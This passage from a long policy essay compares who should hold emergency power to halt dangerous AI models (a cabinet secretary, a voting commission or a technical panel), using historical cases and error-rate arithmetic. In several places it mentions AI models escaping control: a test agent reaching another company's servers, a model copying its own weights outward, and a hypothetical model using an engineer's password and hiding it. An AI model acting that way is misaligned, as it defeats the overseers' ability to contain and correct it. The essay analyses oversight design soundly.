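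Orders would have to be proportionate. The Secretary could start by telling a company to limit access, cut the system's computing power or disable one capability, then order a full shutdown if that wasn't enough. The company would carry out the order, since the bill doesn't give the government its own shutdown switch, but it would have to keep the weights and records for investigators.

The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents in structured testing. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would run gentler tests.

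In the Hugging Face case, though, the test was supposed to stay inside OpenAI's systems. Once the agent was on another company's real servers, the incident was arguably no longer occurring in a test. A Secretary could reasonably read the bill that way, but a developer's lawyer could just as reasonably argue that the whole episode was one evaluation that went wrong.

Even if the Secretary won that argument, the bill might not cover the model. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to outside users, and OpenAI's unreleased model had no customers. The government would have to treat it as part of a product already on sale, which seems hard to justify. The Friday-night model would fall outside the bill for the same two reasons, although a model copying its own weights to an unfamiliar server is close to the bill's examples of lost control. The FRONTIER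 Act has neither gap, but under it the Secretary would have to find that the copying threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which might be hard to judge in the first hours.

An official who can sign a halt order within an hour is of little use if reports take two weeks to reach her. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have 72 hours to report after concluding that the danger is imminent.

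### A secretary or a specialist

The idea of a single decision-maker is older than either bill. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency for frontier AI under one Administrator, who would run a permit system for the riskiest models and have emergency powers to stop dangerous ones.

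A specialist Administrator would often know a model before the emergency, because the agency would have handled its permit application. The Secretary of Commerce, who also oversees tariffs, fisheries, the census and the weather service, might be hearing about the model for the first time. But a specialist would have less influence in a dispute with the White House, and would deal with the same few companies every week, which tends to make regulators sympathetic to them. A specialist who had granted a permit might also be slow to admit that it was a mistake.

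### Phenformin, 1977

Americans have some experience with giving an emergency power to one cabinet member. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the health secretary suspend approval of a drug immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the company gets a hearing afterwards. The secretary may not delegate this power, even to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though an acting secretary may use it.

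Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, used his emergency power in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a rare build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Diabetes specialists disagreed about whether the drug was worth the risk. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee had recommended taking the drug off the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Califano to use his emergency power, and in May the FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure, which can take years.

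Califano was a lawyer and could not settle the medical dispute himself. He asked how severe the harm was, how likely it was to occur before the ordinary procedure ended, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the FDA would probably withdraw it anyway, and whether a milder measure would do. These are sensible questions for a non-specialist, who can answer most of them without deciding which specialists are right about everything. Some doctors who prescribed the drug sued, and a federal judge refused to block the order.

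This case supports the use of a single official fairly well. The experts were split, one person decided, everyone knew who that person was, and the ordinary procedure eventually reached the same result, in November 1978. But Califano didn't act quickly. He signed the order about nine months after the advisory committee's recommendation and three months after the petition, then allowed doctors another 90 days to move patients to other treatments. The delay before he signed came from the time needed to bring a slow-moving scientific dispute to a cabinet secretary and prepare an order that would survive a lawsuit, not from a divided vote.

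Barring delegation probably makes responsibility clearer but decisions slower. Califano's use of the power appears to be the only one since Congress created it in 1962, partly because the FDA can usually persuade a company to withdraw a drug. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly ban delegation, and courts generally presume that a cabinet secretary may delegate a power to subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a later Secretary might hand the halt decision to the Under Secretary. That might be quicker and better informed, but the bill would no longer guarantee that a cabinet member personally approves a halt.

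### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type immediately in a safety emergency. In March 2019 the acting head, Daniel Elwell, had that power but was among the last major regulators in the world to use it.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led an automated system to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA let the model keep flying and ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. A House committee made this estimate public a year later.

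On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union and Britain followed on 12 March. That day Elwell said that the FAA's review had found no basis for a grounding and that other regulators had not supplied data to justify one. Canada grounded the model on 13 March, citing satellite data on the crashed plane's flight path. President Trump announced a US grounding that afternoon, and Elwell signed the order. He cited the satellite data and evidence from the crash site that made the two accidents look alike.

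This case weakens the claim that a single decision-maker will decide quickly. Elwell needed no one's vote, but he was slow because he wanted proof of a link between the crashes. He should have asked whether a link was likely enough to justify parking the planes for a few weeks. With 346 people dead in two nearly new aircraft within five months, it almost certainly was. The single-official design does not deserve all the blame, since a panel of FAA engineers might have waited for the same data, and Elwell acted within hours once he had it.

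Graduated powers are popular with reformers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have tools for closing safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That is probably right, because an official who has only a drastic power may hesitate to use it. But after the first crash, the FAA had a full range of tools and chose a mild one, which let everybody feel that they had dealt with the problem. If an AI law includes milder orders, each should have a date by which the official must either confirm that it worked or go further.

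### One person's mistakes

A single official will sometimes be wrong, and no one else has to agree before the mistake takes effect. Requiring a second signature would prevent some unnecessary halts, but it would also let more real dangers through, so it isn't obviously an improvement.

Defenders of the design can also argue that a false halt is temporary. Under the FRONTIER Act, it expires unless the Secretary makes the case again, with more evidence and after hearing from the developer. This is a good but incomplete answer, because people who have publicly called something a catastrophe are not the best judges of whether they overreacted. If a different official decided after the hearing whether to extend the halt, the first order would be just as fast and any correction would be more believable.

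Missed halts have no such remedy, and many would happen because information never reached the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the forum commentary on the bill, points out that any member of the public can use the bill's incident-reporting channel, but that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. An engineer who told the government that her company was hiding something could therefore lose her job. This omission matters more when the decision depends on one person's judgement, because the design then needs more ways for bad news to reach that person.

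### Pressure from above and from competitors

The President can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, so a President who wants to impose or prevent a halt will usually succeed. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing's chief executive telephoned Trump on 12 March to vouch for the plane, and Trump himself announced the grounding a day later. Nobody has shown that the call delayed Elwell's order, but when a single official is in charge, a company knows exactly which superior to lobby.

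Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, expects the power to do more harm than good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls the Homeland Security version "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He argues in more detail that companies might treat the government's safety requirements as a ceiling and stop competing to do better, but he offers little evidence on how officials would use the orders. Still, the fear of misuse doesn't seem far-fetched after June.

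The usual reply is that political control is the reason for choosing a cabinet secretary. Shutting down a product that millions of people use, on disputed evidence, is a political decision, and voters should be able to punish somebody for it. This argument is stronger when the political pressure is visible. Written reasons, a copy to Congress within three days and an expiry date would make it harder to present a grudge as an emergency. They would do less about a President who quietly wanted no halt, because under the FRONTIER Act a decision not to issue an order leaves no written record.

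A more specific worry is that competitors will lobby for a halt, since a halt on one leading model sends its customers to the others. In June, several companies called senior officials before the order. One official is easier to lobby than a group, if only because there are fewer people to persuade. But barring competitors from contact would be a mistake, because they have skilled testers and reasons to look hard for flaws, and they may find a real danger before the government does. Officials should judge such a finding by whether someone else can reproduce it.

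The FRONTIER Act deals with half of this problem. The developer would see everything the Secretary relied on, including any test report from a rival, and would be best placed to find errors in it. But section 8 has no rule on recording contacts with other companies, so a phone call could change the Secretary's mind without appearing in the file. Requiring the Secretary to log every such contact and attach the log to the copy that goes to Congress would delay an order by a few minutes at most.

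## The case for a commission vote

A commission is a small group of appointed officials, often five, who decide by voting. In the United States, commissioners usually serve fixed terms that end in different years, and the law usually limits each party to a bare majority of the seats. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would use one.

If suspending Anthropic's models in June 2026 had required a vote by a five-member commission, somebody would have had to convince three of its members. If members from the opposing party had also voted for the suspension, it would have been much harder to attribute it to a grudge.

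A member who voted against the order could have published her reasons. A written dissent weakens an order politically, but a judge or a congressional committee can use the dissent to decide which part of the evidence to check first.

### Five votes and their error rates

A group can also be more accurate than any of its members. In a hypothetical commission, each of five members votes to halt 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 30 per cent when it is not. Nobody knows the true rates for AI. If the members judge independently and three votes are enough, the commission halts in 94 per cent of real cases and 16 per cent of false ones.

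The 94 per cent is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or all five members vote to halt. Exactly three members can vote to halt in 10 combinations, each with a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2², for a total of 20 per cent. The chance is 41 per cent for exactly four votes and 33 per cent for all five.

If 10 of 100 alarms were real, one such member acting alone would on average catch 8 of the real dangers and stop 27 harmless models. The majority would catch about 9 real dangers and stop about 15 harmless models. Requiring a second signature on an order reduces mistaken halts but increases missed dangers, whereas a majority vote can reduce both.

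The results depend heavily on how many votes a halt requires. If the vote had to be unanimous, the same five people would halt only 33 per cent of the real dangers and 0.2 per cent of the harmless models. If any one member could order a halt, they would catch over 99.9 per cent of the dangers but also stop 83 per cent of the harmless models.

The best threshold for a halt can be lower than a majority. If a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a false one and one alarm in ten is real, expected harm is lowest when a halt requires two votes out of five, about a third lower than when it requires three. Letting a minority shut down a product has a parallel in the Supreme Court, which agrees to hear a case when only four of its nine justices want to. A two-vote rule would be easier to defend for a three-day halt than for a 90-day one.

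The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the principle in 1785. According to his jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

The theorem also works in reverse when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If a danger is so unfamiliar that each of the five members has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising it, a majority has only a 32 per cent chance, and a larger commission would do even worse. This is a concern with AI because a model might do something that no commissioner has seen before. Choosing members who can read a test report probably matters more than choosing many of them.

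### When all five read the same report

Commissioners facing a Friday-night alarm would not judge independently. All five would receive the same few pages from the same laboratory, so a mistake by the laboratory would mislead them all. In the extreme case, the report alone determines how each member votes, and all five vote the same way. The commission then halts in 80 per cent of real emergencies and 30 per cent of false alarms, the same rates as a single member, whatever the voting rule.

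The middle column of the table assumes that the report determines every member's vote in half of all cases and that members judge independently in the rest. Each cell gives the share of real dangers halted, then the share of harmless models halted.

| Votes needed | Independent judgements | Report settles half the cases | Report settles every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% / 83% | 90% / 57% | 80% / 30% |
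| 2 of 5 | 99% / 47% | 90% / 39% | 80% / 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% / 16% | 87% / 23% | 80% / 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% / 3% | 77% / 17% | 80% / 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% / 0.2% | 56% / 15% | 80% / 30% |

When half the cases are settled in advance, majority rule still beats a lone member, but by much less. More commissioners would hardly help. It would help more to use a second laboratory and to have each member write down a vote, or a probability that can be combined with the others, before hearing colleagues' views. Both steps take time, though the second takes only minutes.

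### Warnings that never reach a vote

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how organisations combine the judgements of fallible people. In their models, people accept or reject projects without being certain which are good. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of each level in turn. In what they called a polyarchy, any one evaluator can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. They also modelled committees and found that the best number of yes votes to require depends on how common good projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

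If a halt is the "project", their work points to a problem that the table leaves out. A commission usually sits at the top of a hierarchy, because its staff decide what the members see. Suppose the staff pass on 80 per cent of real warnings and 30 per cent of false ones. A majority of independent members would halt only 75 per cent of the real dangers, instead of the 94 per cent they would halt if they saw every warning. The vote still helps, because a lone official with the same staff would halt only 64 per cent, but members can't act on warnings that the staff don't pass on.

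Something like this happened at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that licenses American reactors. In late 2001 its staff worried about cracks in metal nozzles on reactor lids and wanted plants inspected by the end of the year, but they let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wait about six weeks longer. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

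The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely because a shutdown would cost the owner money. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Whatever the staff's motive, the plant should have been shut down sooner, and the five commissioners never voted on the delay.

### Three Mile Island and the 1980 plan

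Congress created the NRC in 1974 and gave each commissioner one vote, equal authority and full access to information. The commission faced its first major test on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later, the commissioners debated in Washington whether to advise an evacuation. They had poor telephone links to the plant, and the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to a pair of blind men making decisions. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

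President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss. Other reviews were also harsh. *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a history and critique by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, quotes the finding that "no one is accountable for running the agency." *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, called the NRC's first five years complacent and advised strengthening the chairman if Congress kept the commission.

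Hendrie's trouble on 30 March was mostly bad information, and a single administrator relying on the same telephone lines would have had the same trouble. But a single administrator could have acted on a guess without first discussing it with four colleagues.

Carter and Congress kept the commission anyway. The House staff report reproduces the Senate's four reasons: protecting decisions from party politics, preventing abrupt changes of policy, encouraging careful reasoning, and preserving the agency's special relationship with Congress. These are good reasons for letting a commission write reactor safety rules, but they apply less well to an emergency halt, which is abrupt by design and leaves little time for careful reasoning. Of the four, protection from party politics applies best to a halt.

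Carter's 1980 plan responded to a close government examination of how the commission had handled a real emergency. He amended the plan after critics objected to giving the chairman so much power. Under the amended plan, the commission would still make policy by majority vote, but the chairman could act without consulting the others in an emergency at a facility the commission regulates. The chairman alone would decide whether an emergency existed, and would have to keep the other commissioners informed and give them a full report afterwards.

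### Chairman Jaczko's emergency powers

One commissioner warned the Senate in 1980 that the plan would cause "friction and distrust" and long arguments over the chairman's prerogatives. This happened in 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ran the American response from the agency's operations centre until mid-May, but it was unclear whether his emergency powers applied, because the NRC did not regulate Fukushima.

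Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, asked Jaczko to explain. In a letter of 11 April that the NRC (2011) released, Jaczko replied that the centre was meant to have one official in charge. He added, fairly, that the agency had no procedures for the full commission to manage a response.

The argument soon followed party lines. Democratic Representative Markey's office (2011) defended Jaczko, citing NRC guidance that gave the chairman "sole discretion" to declare an emergency. House Republicans accused Jaczko of behaving like a single administrator. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jaczko fiasco in Congress*, some members of Congress wanted a law restricting the chairman's emergency powers to imminent threats at NRC-licensed plants.

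The agency's inspector general gave the most useful account, partly because it pleased neither side completely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that Jaczko had not exceeded his authority, because his ordinary powers as chief executive covered what he did, and that he had made reasonable efforts to keep his colleagues informed. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* adds that an earlier chairman had set a precedent by using the emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

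But Jaczko never declared whether he was using his emergency powers, and no rule required him to. When the inspector general, a fellow commissioner and members of Congress asked, he gave no clear answer. His colleagues could not tell whether he owed them the full report that the 1980 plan requires after an emergency. An AI law with a similar design should require the chair to sign a dated declaration that expires automatically.

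The inspector general also found that Jaczko had sometimes controlled what the other commissioners read. He told a senior official to change the staff's recommendation in one paper, and had senior managers' views taken out of another. For a body that votes, this is worse than a vague emergency declaration, because a member who edits what the others read can come close to deciding the outcome alone.

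Party balance had mixed effects. All four of Jaczko's colleagues, two Democrats and two Republicans, complained to the White House about his treatment of staff and of the commission. Because they came from both parties, the complaint was hard to dismiss as a partisan attack, though several Democrats in Congress tried. But witnesses told the House Oversight Committee that during a dispute over a nuclear waste site, Jaczko's chief of staff had suggested the three Democratic commissioners "stick together." That evidence comes from a Republican investigation, but the same thing could happen on any commission with party seats.

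Under the 1980 plan, the chairman reports after an emergency, but the other members do not have to ratify what the chairman did. Requiring a ratification vote would help a good deal. Suppose the chair of the imaginary commission can halt a model alone, but the halt lapses after three days unless at least two of the other four members support it. If the members judge independently, the chair would start a halt in 80 per cent of real cases and 30 per cent of false ones. After three days, halts would remain in force in 78 per cent of real cases but only 10 per cent of false ones.

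Ratification would end about two-thirds of the false halts and hardly any of the correct ones, without delaying the first order. It would not address the 20 per cent of real dangers that the chair dismissed. To address those, other members would need the right to call a vote.

### Two boards and a bank run

Commissions can act quickly when they have to. On Thursday, 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and the state closed it the next morning. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and most of the bank's deposits were in accounts far larger than that. Officials feared that if those customers lost money, customers of other banks would start withdrawing theirs on Monday.

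The law allowed full protection for depositors only if the collapse threatened the wider financial system. The boards of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve each had to recommend it by at least a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary then had to agree after consulting the President. Both boards voted unanimously, including the Republicans and Democrats on the FDIC's board. Secretary Janet Yellen approved, and on Sunday evening she and the two agencies announced that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York would get all their money.

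The whole process took a little over two days from the first bank's closure. Critics still argue that the rescue encouraged large depositors to be careless, but hardly anyone says the voting made it too late.

The five FDIC directors, the six Federal Reserve governors then in office and Yellen all agreed because they were watching the same bank run. If they had been as fallible and as independent as the imaginary commissioners, a procedure with so many vetoes would have approved action in only about 53 per cent of real emergencies. Shared evidence removes much of a commission's advantage in accuracy, but it also makes a demanding voting rule workable when the evidence is plain.

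An AI emergency would often be less clear than the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Everyone agreed that the bank had failed and disagreed only about what would happen next, but commissioners looking at a strange test result might disagree about what the model had done. The rescue also pleased the people it affected most directly, while a halt would anger the developer, whose lawyers would spend the weekend calling every commissioner.

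The boards also had practical advantages. Their members worked on banking full time, had staff who knew the law, and had a deadline because markets opened on Monday. A commission that met only when an AI alarm came in would spend its first hours checking which members had the right security clearance. Federal open-meetings law normally requires a week's public notice, although members can vote to shorten it for urgent business and can close some meetings to the public.

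The months before the rescue look much worse. In a review published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had moved too slowly. They kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus while the problems grew. No board vote caused that delay, but an institution used to seeking agreement may act well once a crisis is obvious and poorly just before, when an AI halt would do the most good.

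### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Commissions used to appeal largely because the President couldn't dismiss their members over a disagreement. In 1935, the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress gave members of many other commissions similar protection.

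In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down the FTC members' protection from removal and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove officers who use his power, so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do.

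A US commission that could order AI halts would therefore almost certainly lack the independence from the President that regulatory commissions once had. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the relevant test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An order telling a company to switch off its model would clearly meet that test.

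The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks. One of the two boards in the 2023 rescue therefore still has protected members. A new AI commission would not have the Fed's history, so a lawmaker could not give its members the same protection just by copying the voting rule.

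Commissioners whom the President can dismiss may still disagree with him, and firing three of them during an emergency attracts more attention than privately pressuring one secretary. But five people who all depend on the same person for their jobs have one more reason to make the same mistake. The ruling therefore weakens the statistical case for a commission as well as the political one, especially when everyone in Washington knows what the President wants.

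Congress can still shape how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or prevent it from acting.

A supermajority rule could stop a President from using emergency halts to punish a company he dislikes, as long as the minority seats are filled and the law bases the required number of votes on all seats, including empty ones. It could not make a reluctant commission order a halt. A quorum rule might help a President who wanted no halt, since with a quorum of three he could dismiss three of the five members and leave the other two unable to vote. Congress could guard against that by letting any remaining member issue a short provisional order whenever the commission lacks a quorum.

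## The case for an independent technical panel

Members of an independent technical panel are chosen for their expertise. In the Friday-night case, they would read the model's logs themselves, while a cabinet secretary or commissioner would probably read someone else's summary.

Suppose the logs show that the model used an engineer's password to reach the outside server. That looks like theft to most people. A specialist would ask whether the engineer had left the password in the test instructions, whether the model had tried other passwords first, and whether it had hidden what it was doing. An official who didn't know to ask these questions would decide whether to sign without the answers.

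Better judgement would reduce both false and missed halts. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real, and a specialist would halt 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. She would stop 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. One member of the imaginary commission, acting alone, would stop 8 dangerous models and 27 harmless ones. Nobody has shown that AI specialists are as accurate as this example assumes.

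A panel might also have helped in June 2026. Members with security clearances could have read the Amazon paper before the order went out and told Secretary Lutnick whether other models could do the same things. He might still have signed the order, but he would have been going against the panel's written finding.

### A drug trial that ended in a day

Medicine already relies on panels like this. In a large drug trial, the doctors and the company usually don't know which patients are getting the drug, so a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians looks at the results as they come in. On 2 December 2006 the board for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, reported that 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, after spending about $800 million on it.

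The board could only recommend stopping the trial, but a company that ignored that recommendation would have had to explain itself to regulators and to the families of anyone who died afterwards. The board acted quickly because it was already looking at the data when the problem appeared. Such boards also usually agree before a trial begins on how bad the results must be for them to recommend stopping.

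An AI panel could copy both habits, but it would rarely have such clear evidence. The trial had about 15,000 patients and a comparison group, and deaths are easy to count. The panel on Friday night has only one model and one strange event to judge from.

### Advice, referral and decision

A panel that only advises could write to the Secretary on Friday that the model has probably escaped, and the Secretary could leave the letter unread until Monday. If the panel had a power of referral, the Secretary would have, say, 24 hours after its warning to issue an order or refuse in writing. A panel with the power to decide could stop the model by its own vote. If it had only a veto, the Secretary could not issue a halt without the panel's approval.

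A veto can stop a Secretary from ordering a halt for political reasons, such as punishing a company, while a referral makes it harder for a Secretary to ignore a real danger. Neither power guards against both failures. Congress could give a panel both, though a divided panel could then block an order in a real emergency.

The number of votes required should depend on the power being used. A referral takes a few hours of the Secretary's time and requires a written answer, so a minority of the panel could reasonably be allowed to make one, but shutting down a product should require more votes.

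The US Constitution limits how much a panel could decide on its own. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could not make final decisions that no superior officer could review. Specialists appointed the same way to an AI panel would probably face the same objection if their vote were final. The President could instead appoint them with the Senate's approval, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* he could almost certainly dismiss them too. Congress therefore probably cannot create a panel that both has binding power and is well protected from the President.

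### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for a scientific panel that can warn about general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members must have expertise in AI and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must make their interests public.

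Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which set up the panel, makes an alert a collective decision, so an alarmed member has to win a vote to send one.

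That is a sensible protection against cranks, but it also slows warnings. A panel of 60 people with other jobs might need days to read the evidence and vote. Since an alert stops nothing by itself, a small group on call could safely have the power to send one.

After an alert, the Commission may investigate once it has informed a board of member-state representatives. It can demand documents and test the model itself, or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to test it. If the panel wants information that only the developer has, it must ask the Commission to request it. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can act without one, so the panel's power is closer to advice than to a referral that forces a decision.

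Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company, and can make any promises the company offers legally binding.

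The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can skip that step, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. An emergency halt seems possible under the Act, although its drafters plainly expected a slower process. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, so they would not obviously stop a training run, or a model that a developer in California uses only inside the company.

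The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December, but Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish one.

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would assign the technical work to private firms, which it calls independent verification organisations. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a developer to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have the right to see unredacted records, examine systems and question staff, and would report at least every six months. It would therefore know the model before any emergency, unlike a panel assembled after one began.

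Under the bill, a verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have the final say on a halt. The verifier must do so within 72 hours of determining that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses such a risk, so it has no deadline while it is still debating the question internally. The bill partly covers this gap. If the verifier concludes that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, it must report within seven days on whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.

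State attorneys general could also sign up to receive referrals. They couldn't order a halt, but a Secretary who wanted to suppress a warning would know that other people had read it.

The EU panel may send a warning on suspicion, while an American verifier must send one, but only after reaching a conclusion. A better rule for emergencies would probably combine the EU's low threshold with the American duty to warn. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security can get a second opinion by ordering an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or check an earlier one. If two verifiers disagreed, the Secretary would learn of it before issuing a final order, though perhaps not before a provisional one.

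Smaller developers would have no verifier. The Secretary could still halt their models, but no outside specialist would have a duty to warn of danger.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four outside experts who advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies the legal and technical design of AI regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, who studies the governance of science and technology. The group is well suited to writing rules, but not to judging whether a log file shows that an AI has escaped.

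The recommendations separate those tasks. Licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials would hold the shutdown power. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

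*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News report relaying Anadolu Agency, describes a proposal that would let officials issue emergency orders in response to an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

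None of this is law, but California's legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to give the state "real shutdown authority".

A proposed California ballot measure would go much further and let experts decide by vote. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a plan for a state AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members, who would be required to have specified expertise. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, the commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, certify independent evaluators and carry out audits. It would also certify the companies' protection plans each year, so issuing an emergency order might mean admitting that it had approved an inadequate plan.

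### Mpox, 2022

In July 2022 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had to decide whether an outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox, was an international emergency. International health rules required him to consider the advice of an emergency committee of outside specialists, but left the decision to him. The committee had advised against a declaration in June. When it met again on 21 July, it could not reach a consensus. Tedros later said nine members had opposed declaring an emergency and six had supported it.

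Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, reportedly the first time a WHO chief had done so without the committee's support. More than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease, and five had died. Tedros said that the outbreak had spread fast, through new forms of transmission that scientists understood too little, and that it met the legal criteria. He did not claim that the danger was extreme, and the WHO rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe.

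The WHO also published the committee's arguments on both sides. Members who favoured a declaration cited rising case numbers and the chance that the virus would establish itself more widely. Opponents noted that most patients were mildly ill and that the outbreak was concentrated in a dozen countries, mainly among men who have sex with men. Some feared that a declaration would increase stigma, particularly where homosexuality is a crime.

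Many public health specialists welcomed the decision, and Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, praised Tedros for it. Some African scientists asked why the world had paid so little attention to decades of outbreaks in Africa. The United States declared its own emergency on 4 August. In October the committee agreed that the outbreak still met the criteria, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023 on its advice.

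The committee's later agreement suggests that Tedros was right, or at least reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the nine were wrong in July. Cases began to fall within weeks, partly because people at risk changed their behaviour and got vaccinated. Nobody knows how much the declaration contributed.

The vote does show, though, how a panel's powers and voting rules can change the outcome. If the committee had held the decision or a veto, there would have been no declaration. If a two-fifths minority could have forced a decision, the six would have been just enough. Because the committee only advised, the decision was Tedros's, and he could explain why he sided with the minority.

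Overruling the committee was also easier than overruling an AI panel would be. A WHO declaration brings money and attention, along with recommendations that governments can ignore, while an AI halt would require a company to shut down its main product.

### Who picks the panel

Whoever chooses the panel's members can influence its decision. Suppose that 24 of a country's 60 qualified specialists would halt a particular model and 36 would not. An official who knew their views could pick five who all favoured a halt or five who all opposed one. Drawing five names at random would prevent this, but the panel would then have a majority for a halt about 31 per cent of the time, so the decision would depend partly on luck.

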